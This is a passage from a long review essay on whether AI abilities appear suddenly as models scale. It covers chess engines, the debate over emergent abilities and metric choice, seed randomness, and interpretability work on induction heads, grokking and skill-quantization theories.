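Chess is a clear case of crossing a threshold. In *Kasparov on Human and Machine Chess* (2010), the games researcher Jesper Juul quotes Kasparov as recalling that computers "quickly went from too weak to too strong" and that matches were interesting only between 1994 and 2004. Steady progress would produce such a window, since a program that gains 45 rating points a year goes from 225 points behind the champion to 225 ahead in ten years. Computers also improved gradually against grandmasters in the Harvard Cup, a series of fast games,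 taking 16% of the points in 1989, 25% in 1991 and 35% in 1995.

In Hippke's data, Stockfish 8 improved most per doubling of computing power at the slowest speeds he tested, so there was no long stretch in which extra computing did nothing, and no abrupt gain.

Speed alone did not give chess programs a new mechanism. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, his 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, Kasparov complained that new programs still relied on search concepts from the 1960s and 1970s. He argued that developers had no commercial reason to try anything else while brute force played the best chess. His description of the basic method was fair, but it left out how much more selective the search had become. The new mechanism, learned evaluation, came a few years later.

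A program can apply the rules of chess perfectly, so it can calculate the exact position after any sequence of moves, with very little computation and without acting in the real world. More operations therefore reliably let it look further ahead. A doctor or a negotiator has no such list of legal replies, and a faster computer cannot look ahead through consequences that nobody knows how to simulate. Deep Blue was an extreme case of specialisation, with chess rules built into its chips. *The Chess Master and the Computer* quotes the neural network researcher Igor Aleksander, who called Kasparov's defeat a triumph for programmers but not one that competes with the intelligence people use to lead their lives.

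Moravec expected general-purpose machines to match people in more common skills as they became more powerful than Deep Blue. Chess alone cannot support this prediction. It shows that a machine with much less computing power than a brain can win at one task, but other tasks may need quite different amounts of power, and programs for them may be harder or easier to find.

Simon and Munakata drew nearly the opposite lesson in 1997. They wrote that speed alone cannot solve complex problems, and that knowledge would gradually replace brute-force search as the main tool. Human programmers could not supply enough of that knowledge, they argued, so machines would have to learn patterns. Chess programs did come to rely on learned patterns, but they also kept the search, and the learning required a great deal of computing.

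## Whether new abilities appear suddenly as models grow

In Hippke's chess experiments, Stockfish 8 gained strength from the first doublings of its speed. Researchers have reported a different pattern in language models, where scores on some tasks stay at chance over a huge range of training compute and then rise steeply. If those reports are right, a developer could use ten times as much compute and see no improvement on a task, then increase compute tenfold again and get a model that does it well. Much of the debate is about whether the pattern comes from the models or from the way researchers score them.

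### Emergence in physics and in language models

Researchers call such abilities emergent, a term with a long history in physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all matter, living or not, but denied that knowing those laws is enough to reconstruct the rest of science. Chemistry obeys the laws of physics, for example, but nobody can derive all of chemistry from them. Anderson wrote that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear" (quoted in Strogatz, Walker and colleagues, 2022, *Fifty years of ‘More is different’*).

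Emergence does not have to be sudden. *Large Language Models and Emergence* gives the example of a fluid. In principle a physicist could track the position and momentum of every molecule, but a few bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass are enough to predict the flow. The fluid's behaviour is emergent because this shorter description works without the molecular details. Some emergent properties do appear suddenly. When iron cools below about 770°C, the magnetic fields of its atoms begin to line up, a change that physicists call a phase transition.

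Wei and colleagues started from a definition, rooted in Anderson's essay, that emergence occurs when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior". For language models, they narrowed this to abilities that appear only in larger models and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from smaller ones, and they compared the pattern to a phase transition. Suddenness and surprise, which Anderson's idea does not require, thus became central to the term's meaning in AI.

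"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) compiles published results for five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. It comes from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many researchers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters). LaMDA models rose above chance at about 10²³ FLOP (68 billion parameters).

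Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3's design or training objective was to blame, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM kept GPT-3's general design and scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is one of the better cases for brute-force scaling, because a larger model of the same kind succeeded where experts had blamed the method. However, PaLM's training data and some design details also differed from GPT-3's, so scale may not explain all of the improvement.

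The amount of compute at which an ability appears depends on how developers train the model. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion performed near chance, but a version of PaLM with only 62 billion did better. Some techniques for improving models also seemed to work only above a certain model size. Training models to follow instructions hurt performance in those with 8 billion parameters or fewer and improved it at 68 billion, but another team soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion parameters and a different design.

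### The argument that scoring creates the jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from researchers' choice of metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that loss falls as a power law in model size, as in Kaplan and colleagues' fit. The probability of getting one token right, p = exp(−loss), then rises smoothly with size.

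If a model gets each token right with probability p, and a researcher counts a k-token answer only when every token is right, the score is about p^k. This compounding makes steady progress look like a breakthrough. If the researcher instead counts the wrong tokens, the expected number is about k(1 − p), which falls in proportion to the error rate. The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit this is false but consider it close enough to reproduce the published curves.

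*Large Language Models and Emergence* cites GPT-3's results on three-digit addition as an example of emergence. Those results show how much the scoring matters. If every answer had three digits and errors were independent, the accuracy per digit would be the cube root of the share of correct sums.

| Parameters | Correct sums | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
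| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The implied accuracy per digit does not accelerate as the models grow. It rises by 21 percentage points over the first doubling in size and by 50 points over roughly the next four doublings. The share of correct sums in the table seems to jump between the last two models, but the last model is 13 times the size of the one before, and even a gradual rise looks sudden if no model in between is tested.

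Short tests can hide progress too. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will score zero on about nine in ten 100-question tests. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore expected longer tests to reveal some ability in models that seemed to have none.

They checked this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. When only exact answers counted, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens a person would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer,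 as the formula predicts. This is strong evidence about these two tasks, although four models are few for judging how smooth a curve is.

### The survey of BIG-Bench and the vision experiments

OpenAI let outsiders query GPT-3, but most other models in the debate were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-Bench scores. They looked for jumps with an existing measure, the emergence score, which divides the gap between the highest and lowest scores by the typical change from one model size to the next (the square root of the median squared change). The emergence score is positive when the best score comes from a larger model than the worst. Five models of increasing size that score 25%, 26%, 25%, 27% and 60% get an emergence score of about 22, while five that rise evenly from 20% to 60% get 4.

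At most five of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench showed possible emergence. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% of the cases came from two metrics: exact string match, which counts only a perfect answer, and multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. If emergence were a property of the tasks and models, it should appear under all reasonable metrics. The 92% figure is weaker evidence that the choice of metric explains the apparent emergence if researchers also used those two metrics for most of the tasks.

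Multiple-choice grade can turn a tiny change into a full point. Suppose a question has two options, and successively larger models assign the right one probabilities of 0.40, 0.49 and 0.51. Their grades are 0, 0 and 1, while their Brier scores, which for two outcomes are the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right answer, are 0.36, 0.26 and 0.24. LaMDA's apparent jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score. However, the average grade on a long test jumps only if models start getting many of the questions right at about the same size. If those sizes varied widely, the average would rise smoothly, so the metric alone doesn't fully explain a jump.

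The team also deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, for which it knew of no reports of sudden abilities. It trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved steadily on single images but seemed to improve suddenly when the test required several correct answers in a row.

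These experiments show that a metric can make a smoothly improving network appear to improve suddenly, but not that this happened in every reported case. The paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer made a stronger claim in an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

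### Replies to the argument about metrics

One reply is that people often need exact success. A bookkeeper cannot use a total with four correct digits out of five, and a program with one fatal error doesn't run. If scaling takes a model from almost never right to usually right, the change in its usefulness is real even if its accuracy per token rose gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on human preferences. Someone who makes this reply can still say that crossing a threshold matters, but can no longer claim that the model itself changed abruptly.

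Wei and colleagues had already measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks with apparent jumps. The loss fell as models grew, even among small models whose all-or-nothing scores were still near chance. That supports Schaeffer's view that the small models were making progress the scores didn't show. But Wei and colleagues couldn't tell from the falling loss at what model size the scores would rise sharply.

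In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave evidence of jumps that do not depend on the metric. They compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of the same text. Models with equal loss performed equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level, even under continuous metrics. Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining emergent abilities by low loss instead of large size.

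On this account, a small model can gain an emergent ability by training for longer. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with the corrected constants, gives a loss of about 2.13 for a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens. A model half that size reaches the same loss after about 500 billion tokens, using a quarter more compute, so either both models should have the ability or neither should. Compute still matters because it lowers the loss, but size matters only through its effect on the loss. The result also makes it less likely that measurement alone explains the sudden gains on tasks where continuous metrics show the threshold.

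It is unclear how many reported jumps would still appear under a different metric. The 8% sometimes quoted seems to be the remainder after Schaeffer and colleagues attributed 92% of the cases to two metrics. The remaining cases came from other metrics, some of which can also exaggerate small improvements, so 8% is not a count of confirmed jumps. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that metrics explain some reported cases but not all. It cites sharp transitions that researchers observed in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples, and inside networks during training.

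### Why smooth curves can still be hard to predict

Even if every jump disappeared under a better metric, developers might still fail to foresee new abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues redrew their curves after the largest model had been built. A forecaster has only the smaller models and must know which measure will keep improving smoothly, and how far it will improve.

Early scores are often consistent with very different later scores. Suppose three models, each twice the size of the one before, score about 1%, 2% and 4%. An S-shaped curve that levels off at 20% and one that approaches 100% can both fit these scores to within half a percentage point, a difference too small for a small test to detect. After six more doublings, the first curve reaches about 19% and the second about 72%.

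A good forecast of a smooth measure can also leave wide uncertainty about whether a model will succeed at a task. Suppose a developer predicts that the next model will get 95% of tokens right, give or take two percentage points. If a task requires 20 correct tokens in a row, the expected success rate is 36%, with a range from 23% to 54%.

With multiple-choice questions, a forecaster also has to predict the probabilities the model will assign to the wrong options. A larger model might assign a probability of 0.3 to the right answer, up from 0.2 in a smaller model, while the probability of a tempting wrong answer rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The larger model assigns a higher probability to the right answer, but it chooses the wrong answer where the smaller model chose the right one.

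Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, offer a partial solution. They found that fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of a particular task, makes an ability appear in weaker models, and that how much weaker depends on the amount of task data. By fine-tuning existing models on varying amounts of data, a developer can estimate how capable a model must be to show the ability without this extra training, even if every existing model still performs at chance.

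This result also suggests that weaker models can often learn tasks that have too few examples in ordinary text. But the method works only if someone has identified the task and collected data for it, so it cannot reveal an ability that nobody thought to test.

### How often task scores follow a predictable curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often scores are predictable in practice. They used 46 tasks from an earlier study that had trained models of many sizes on several collections of text. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) met that standard.

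The other 28 tasks fell into five groups: as models grew, scores fell, rose and then fell, varied noisily, showed no clear trend, or followed an S-curve, which Lourie and colleagues call "breakthrough" scaling. Only the last group resembles the jumps that Wei and colleagues described, so the 61% figure for irregular tasks does not measure how often abilities appear suddenly.

Measuring loss on a different text can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues looked at models trained on C4 and RedPajama, two large text collections. Among models with equal loss on C4, those trained on RedPajama did better on the reading test CoQA, but among models with equal loss on computer code, those trained on C4 did better. Du and colleagues' finding was for models trained on the same collection of text. Equal loss is a good guide to equal ability among such models, but a much weaker one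 when the training data differ.

Small changes in how models are tested can also affect whether a trend appears. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies. Scores on Commonsense QA rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used more answer choices, among other differences. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models, with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, covered too narrow a range of loss. A trend did appear in the other study, which covered a wider range.

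The BoolQ result is a reason for caution about the 39%. Some trendless tasks might become predictable with larger models or longer tests, and Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques may overcome the problem. Their data also came from only two projects. Still, their evidence shows that a smooth scaling law for loss doesn't guarantee a smooth one for every task.

### How luck in training can produce a jump

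A network's parameters start at random values, which depend on a number called the seed. Most scaling charts show one training run at each size, so readers cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks that differed only in their seeds.

In one experiment, researchers trained 200 networks at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results split into two clusters, with some networks doing well on the longer numbers and others failing. As the networks grew, the share of networks that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

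Suppose that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of training runs succeed at five increasing model sizes, and that successful runs score 90% and failed ones 5%. The average score then rises by 17 percentage points at each step. A developer who trains one model per size might see scores of 5%, 5%, 5%, 90% and 90% and conclude that the ability appears suddenly at the fourth size. With other random seeds, the jump might have come at the second size or the fifth.

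Zhao and colleagues checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the two clusters. They replaced the exact score with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer, and the clusters remained. They also found a true minimum size. Networks with a single layer never generalised to longer numbers, however wide they were, although they added perfectly at the lengths they had trained on. With three layers, some runs suddenly succeeded, but most still failed, so a chart showing one run per size would probably have made the threshold look too high.

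To test language models without training each one from scratch, the team took two versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the last attention layer and output layer of each to random values. They trained 80 copies of each version on a mixture of news text and questions from the exam MMLU. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller models split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. All the larger models scored around 25% or higher. The split persisted when the team measured loss instead of accuracy.

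This experiment is less dramatic than it sounds because the copies near zero had failed to learn the format of a multiple-choice answer, a much smaller failure than not learning the subjects. The 80 copies also shared most of their original training, so they were not independent models.

A more revealing test required networks to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order, and new sentences revealed which rule a network had learned. Three-layer networks scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Six-layer networks were more consistent, and most scored 100%, but some had learned the wrong rule and scored 0%.

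Random seeds may also explain some of the irregular curves that Lourie and colleagues found. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues saw the average score fall over part of the range of model sizes because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

### Sudden learning within one training run

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked when abilities appeared during training. They used Pythia, a family of language models saved at many stages of training, and examined ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of characters. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all those with 160 million or 410 million parameters did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely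 between seeds.

The probability that a model assigned to the right character stayed very small, then rose sharply between two neighbouring saved copies of the model. Late in training, copies were saved every 1,000 steps of a 143,000-step run. Because probability is continuous, all-or-nothing scoring cannot account for the jump. The gain coincided with a change in attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens it uses. When the researchers transferred the later copy's attention patterns into the earlier copy, they recovered most of the improvement.

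When models learn a skill suddenly during training, the skill can also appear suddenly as model size increases. If a developer trains every model for the same number of steps, the larger ones may learn the skill before training ends and the smaller ones may not. With more steps, some of the smaller models would catch up, which fits Du and colleagues' view that size has no special role. These models are very small by current standards, however, and Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested one prompt per task.

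They also built an artificial task in which each of 16 output bits depended on three of 16 input bits. The total loss fell in steps, with a step occurring when the network learned which input bits to use for one of the outputs. When the researchers built the correct attention pattern into the network, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once. In a related task, learning went from smooth to abrupt as the inputs got longer. Whether a gain is sudden therefore depends partly on how hard it is to find the relevant information.

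Experiments like this suggest how a smooth scaling law and sudden abilities could both be real. If a language model's loss consisted of 10,000 equal parts, and each disappeared suddenly at a different time, each disappearance would lower the loss by only 0.01% of its original value, so the overall curve would look smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a similar hypothesis, in which networks learn many separate subtasks, and call it very interesting. Nobody has shown that ordinary text breaks down into such parts.

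*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. This makes it harder to attribute the changes to any one metric, although the measures are related and might all respond to the same minor change.

### Whether the word "emergence" is earned

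David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who wrote *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think that neither side of the dispute over metrics is discussing emergence in the scientific sense. A sudden rise in a score is neither necessary nor sufficient. They say the term typically applies when a system meets at least some of five conditions:

1. Adding components produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description.
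2. The system reorganises suddenly, as in a phase transition.
3. It uses compressed internal representations.
4. It discovers new basic elements for encoding regularities.
5. It can use what it learned on one task to solve others.

They also distinguish two sources of complexity. In a gas or a crystal, simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour. A language model gets much of its complexity from the text it learns from, and training adjusts every parameter individually. An ability that appears in such a system may therefore be better described as learned. To justify calling it emergent, researchers would have to identify the simpler description and explain how it arises from the network's parts.

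This is a fair criticism, since "emergence" now covers both surprising test scores and any skill that developers did not train for directly. But the five conditions are looser than they appear. If only some of them have to hold, a model that transfers a skill to unfamiliar tasks already meets part of the standard for emergence, and the list sets no minimum number of conditions.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator is highly capable, but it cannot adapt its methods to a new kind of problem. They associate intelligence with doing "more with less", as when a physicist uses the inverse square law for gravity, light and sound. They think language models may have emergent capabilities at best, and see little reason to expect intelligence from training aimed at benchmarks. Checking whether scores rise suddenly or smoothly does not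 test this claim. A better test would measure how few ideas a model needs to solve a growing range of problems, which is close to what Chollet wants to measure.

### Abrupt gains in the largest models

A jump in an all-or-nothing score is no longer good evidence that a model changed abruptly. Researchers would also need to see the jump in a continuous measure, using enough test questions and enough model sizes around it. Small networks have shown jumps that meet this standard, so the strongest version of the mirage argument, that sudden gains are only a product of the scoring, is wrong.

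No one knows how often the largest models gain abilities this way, mainly because repeating their training runs costs too much. Branwen estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million to train, so training 80 copies with different seeds would have cost about $400 million. Developers usually train one flagship model, so they see only one of the possible outcomes.

Suddenness matters less to the question of brute-force scaling than the debate over it suggests. PaLM's success at Word in Context would be just as useful if a dozen models of intermediate size had shown gradual improvement. Suddenness matters more to people who have to plan for new abilities, because gradual change gives them some warning. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it is still an open question which of these changes in behaviour reflect a genuine change in a model's internal mechanisms.

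## Whether networks acquire new internal mechanisms

Researchers have to examine a network's parts to find out whether it has begun to compute its answers in a new way. The field that does this is called mechanistic interpretability. Its researchers look for circuits, which are sets of parts that together carry out one task. They test a proposed circuit by switching off one of its parts. If this ruins the answers, the network depends on that part. They also scramble everything outside the circuit, and if the answers survive, the circuit is enough for the task.

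Most of this work follows networks through training, and much less of it compares networks of different sizes. A mechanism that appears halfway through training is evidence of what further training can produce at a fixed size, but not that a larger network has mechanisms a smaller one could never form.

### Induction heads

The best-studied example in language models is the induction head, which continues patterns from earlier in the text. A transformer divides its attention among many heads, each of which selects some earlier tokens and copies information from them. Suppose the text so far consists of five tokens: "Mrs", "Quill", "sat", "and" and "Mrs". Two heads in different layers then work together:

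1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Quill" now also records that the previous token was "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer searches for a position whose previous token was "Mrs", and finds "Quill".
3. This later head, the induction head, makes "Quill" more likely as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, even random ones that never occurred together in training, so the model is following a procedure rather than looking up a stored phrase. An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to do this, because the second head uses the first head's output.

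*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined saved copies of 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. It measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, as the drop in loss from the 50th token to the 500th. The drop was less than 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, then reached about 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there. In terms of probability, the later position's advantage rose from a factor of at most 1.16 to about 1.5. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the overall loss curve has a bump there. One-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

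The models' errors changed too. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter". After the window, a model was worse at predicting "Potter" there because it now gave "Dursley" a higher probability.

Two experiments suggest that induction heads cause the improvement. In the first, the team changed the design so that a single head could match on the previous token. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper ones developed it earlier than usual. In the second, the team switched off induction heads in small attention-only models, and almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They had no such test for the largest models, and had only 15 saved copies of some of them. Other mechanisms that form at the same time could explain part of the gain in large models.

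Later work reproduced the sudden change in simpler settings. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found that, in a controlled task, the fall in loss coincided with the formation of induction circuits. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed that, in a minimal task, the training time needed for induction heads to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would roughly quadruple the training time.

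All this is evidence about training time. Olsson and colleagues found that models of different sizes gained about the same amount of in-context learning, by their measure, after training on a similar amount of text. A network with at least two layers acquires this mechanism if it trains for long enough, even if it is not especially large. Size still seems to matter for more demanding uses of context, since GPT-3's larger versions benefited more from worked examples. In the team's 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that copied random sequences also matched words across English, French and German, which suggests that one basic mechanism can support more abstract skills. However, the team selected these examples and did not work out how those heads operate.

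### Grokking and the switch from memory to method

Grokking is a delayed jump from memorising answers to solving new cases. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in arithmetic tables, including one for division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 like the hours on a clock. They gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol and trained it on half the table. It was nearly perfect on that half within 1,000 steps. It showed very little ability on the other half until 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to become nearly perfect there.

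The network and its data stayed the same throughout, so this is an unusually pure case of more compute producing a new ability. A researcher who stopped after 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise. But networks trained on a more complicated formula, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, never generalised within the allotted training, even with 95% of the table.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. Their one-layer transformer added numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The algorithm treats numbers as angles:

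1. The network converts a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
2. It adds the angles using standard identities, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

A single value of k separates the candidates poorly. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by one still gets 0.71, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network added the results for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would get 5 and an answer wrong by one would get about −2. Removing any one of these five frequencies from the network's output made its predictions much worse. Removing everything else from the output reduced the loss by 70%.

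Knowing the algorithm let the team track its growth. They calculated a restricted loss, using only the five frequencies, and an excluded loss, which removes those frequencies and measures performance on the training questions. The first falls as the new method improves, and the second rises as the network stops relying on memory. Training went through three phases, measured in epochs, or passes through the training data:

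| Epochs | What the network was doing | Loss on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorising the training answers | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Building the angle method | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Discarding the memorised answers | Falls suddenly |

So the mechanism grew gradually for 8,000 epochs before the test score jumped. Performance on the training questions hardly changed while the network replaced one way of answering them with another. This is a real example of the imagined switch between two addition programs described earlier.

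Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the parameters and so favours solutions that work with smaller ones. This supports Branwen's conjecture, at least for a tiny network, that a general method can displace memorised sums because it is more economical. Their networks grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularisation, as such constraints are called. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their division example, so grokking does not always require it.

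The team had to know the five final frequencies to calculate the progress measures, and even then the team could not predict when the jump would come. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which networks trained with different settings learned different circuits for this same task.

Grokking also depends heavily on how researchers train the network. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in image, language and molecule tasks, and eliminated it in arithmetic tasks. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, the delay disappeared when the network had enough training data. Language models usually see each piece of text only once or a few times, so a long delay between perfect memorisation and generalisation is a doubtful model of how they learn.

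### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

A model can learn skills suddenly and still have a smooth loss curve if each jump is small enough. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) build a theory on this idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. In their theory, a model's knowledge consists of many separate pieces, called quanta, each of which it has either learned or not. The model learns the most frequently useful quanta first, and the frequencies follow a power law, so that the kth quantum is useful in a share of cases proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

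In a toy version with α = 1, the first skill is relevant in 61% of cases, the second in 15% and the third in 7%. Suppose the loss on each case is 1 if the model lacks the relevant skill and 0 otherwise. The average loss is then the share of cases that need a skill the model hasn't learned.

| Skills learned | Average loss | Drop from learning the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.005 |
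| 100 | 0.0060 | 0.00006 |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0.0000006 |

The loss follows a power law, falling to roughly a tenth with each tenfold increase in the number of skills learned, even though the network learns each skill all at once.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network twice as large can hold twice as many skills. In the toy version, training twice as long yields only about 1.4 times as many if the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it is useful. The theory therefore treats model size and training time as separate limits. It predicts that scale adds rarer skills to common ones and that a skill's frequency in the data determines when the network learns it. It gives no reason to expect a network to learn a skill that is never useful on the training text.

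Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. For each subtask, a network had to compute whether the number of ones among three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. Some subtasks appeared more often than others, with frequencies that followed a power law. Networks learned each subtask suddenly as they grew or trained for longer, while their average loss fell along a power law. The team had built the data to fit the explanation, so the result shows only that it can work.

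Their test on real language is much weaker. Across six Pythia models, loss fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 0.083. Under the theory, this implies that the frequency of skills should fall with their rank as a power of −1.08. To look for skills, the team grouped 10,000 tokens by how training on each one would change the smallest model's parameters. Group sizes fell with rank as a power of about −1.24. The team put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory, but the test could hardly have ruled it out.

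Predictions for some tokens improved suddenly at a particular model size, but most improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that tokens in the larger group depend on several skills, though they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. Because each size was trained only once, some of the sudden improvements could also be luck. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

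### Combining skills and connecting them

The quantization model treats skills as independent, but most useful tasks need several at once. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) represent language as a network linking skills to short pieces of text, where understanding each piece takes a random combination of skills. They measure competence by multiple-choice questions about the text. They prove that if the error rate on these questions tracks the part of the loss above its minimum possible value, competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills.

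Combinations of skills quickly outnumber the training examples. Four skills can be chosen from 10,000 in about 4 × 10¹⁴ ways, but Chinchilla trained on only 1.4 × 10¹² tokens. A model that can handle even a tenth of those combinations must handle many it has never seen. If the theory is right, scale can bring abilities that go beyond anything in the training text, even if that text contained every underlying skill.

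The result is a mathematical derivation, not an experiment on trained networks. It assumes that scaling laws hold and that performance on the comprehension questions closely tracks the loss. It does not explain how a model combines skills internally. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" because competence improves gradually.

Other theories explain sharp changes by assuming that skills depend on one another. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), models build advanced skills from basic ones. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) compares emergence to percolation, the mathematics of when scattered links join into one large connected cluster.

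A chart of nouns and properties can have a link for each pair that a model has seen together, such as "man" and "walks". At first the links form small, separate clusters. At a critical number of links, many of the clusters join up, and a model could use the connections to judge pairs it has never seen. If the links are random, the critical number is about the square root of the number of possible pairs. With 400 nouns and 10,000 properties, there are 4 million possible pairs, so the threshold is about 2,000 links. With four times as many properties, it would double to about 4,000.

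To test the idea, Lubana and colleagues trained transformers on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which properties each noun could have, so that a man could walk but a telephone could not. Performance on several narrower tasks began to improve suddenly once a model had learned the grammar and these rules. The percolation model predicted how the point where improvement began moved when the team changed the language's structure.

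This is better evidence than a sudden jump in one score, because several tasks improved together and the researchers could identify what the model had just learned. It differs from the basic quantization model, in which each skill is learned at its own time. But the experiment varied the amount of training data, not model size, and nobody has a complete list of the rules of real language to check a model against.

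### The same tasks in larger models

To test whether size itself brings new mechanisms, researchers have to compare how small and large models perform the same task. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues did this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), following Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. In one of their four tasks, a model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name.

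Models with 160 million or more parameters used largely the same algorithm, and its main parts appeared after similar amounts of training text. Individual attention heads sometimes stopped performing their function late in training, but other heads replaced them and the model kept using the same algorithm. Some details differed slightly between sizes. For example, the 160-million-parameter model did not use a type of head that detects repeated names. The larger models' circuits generally had more parts.

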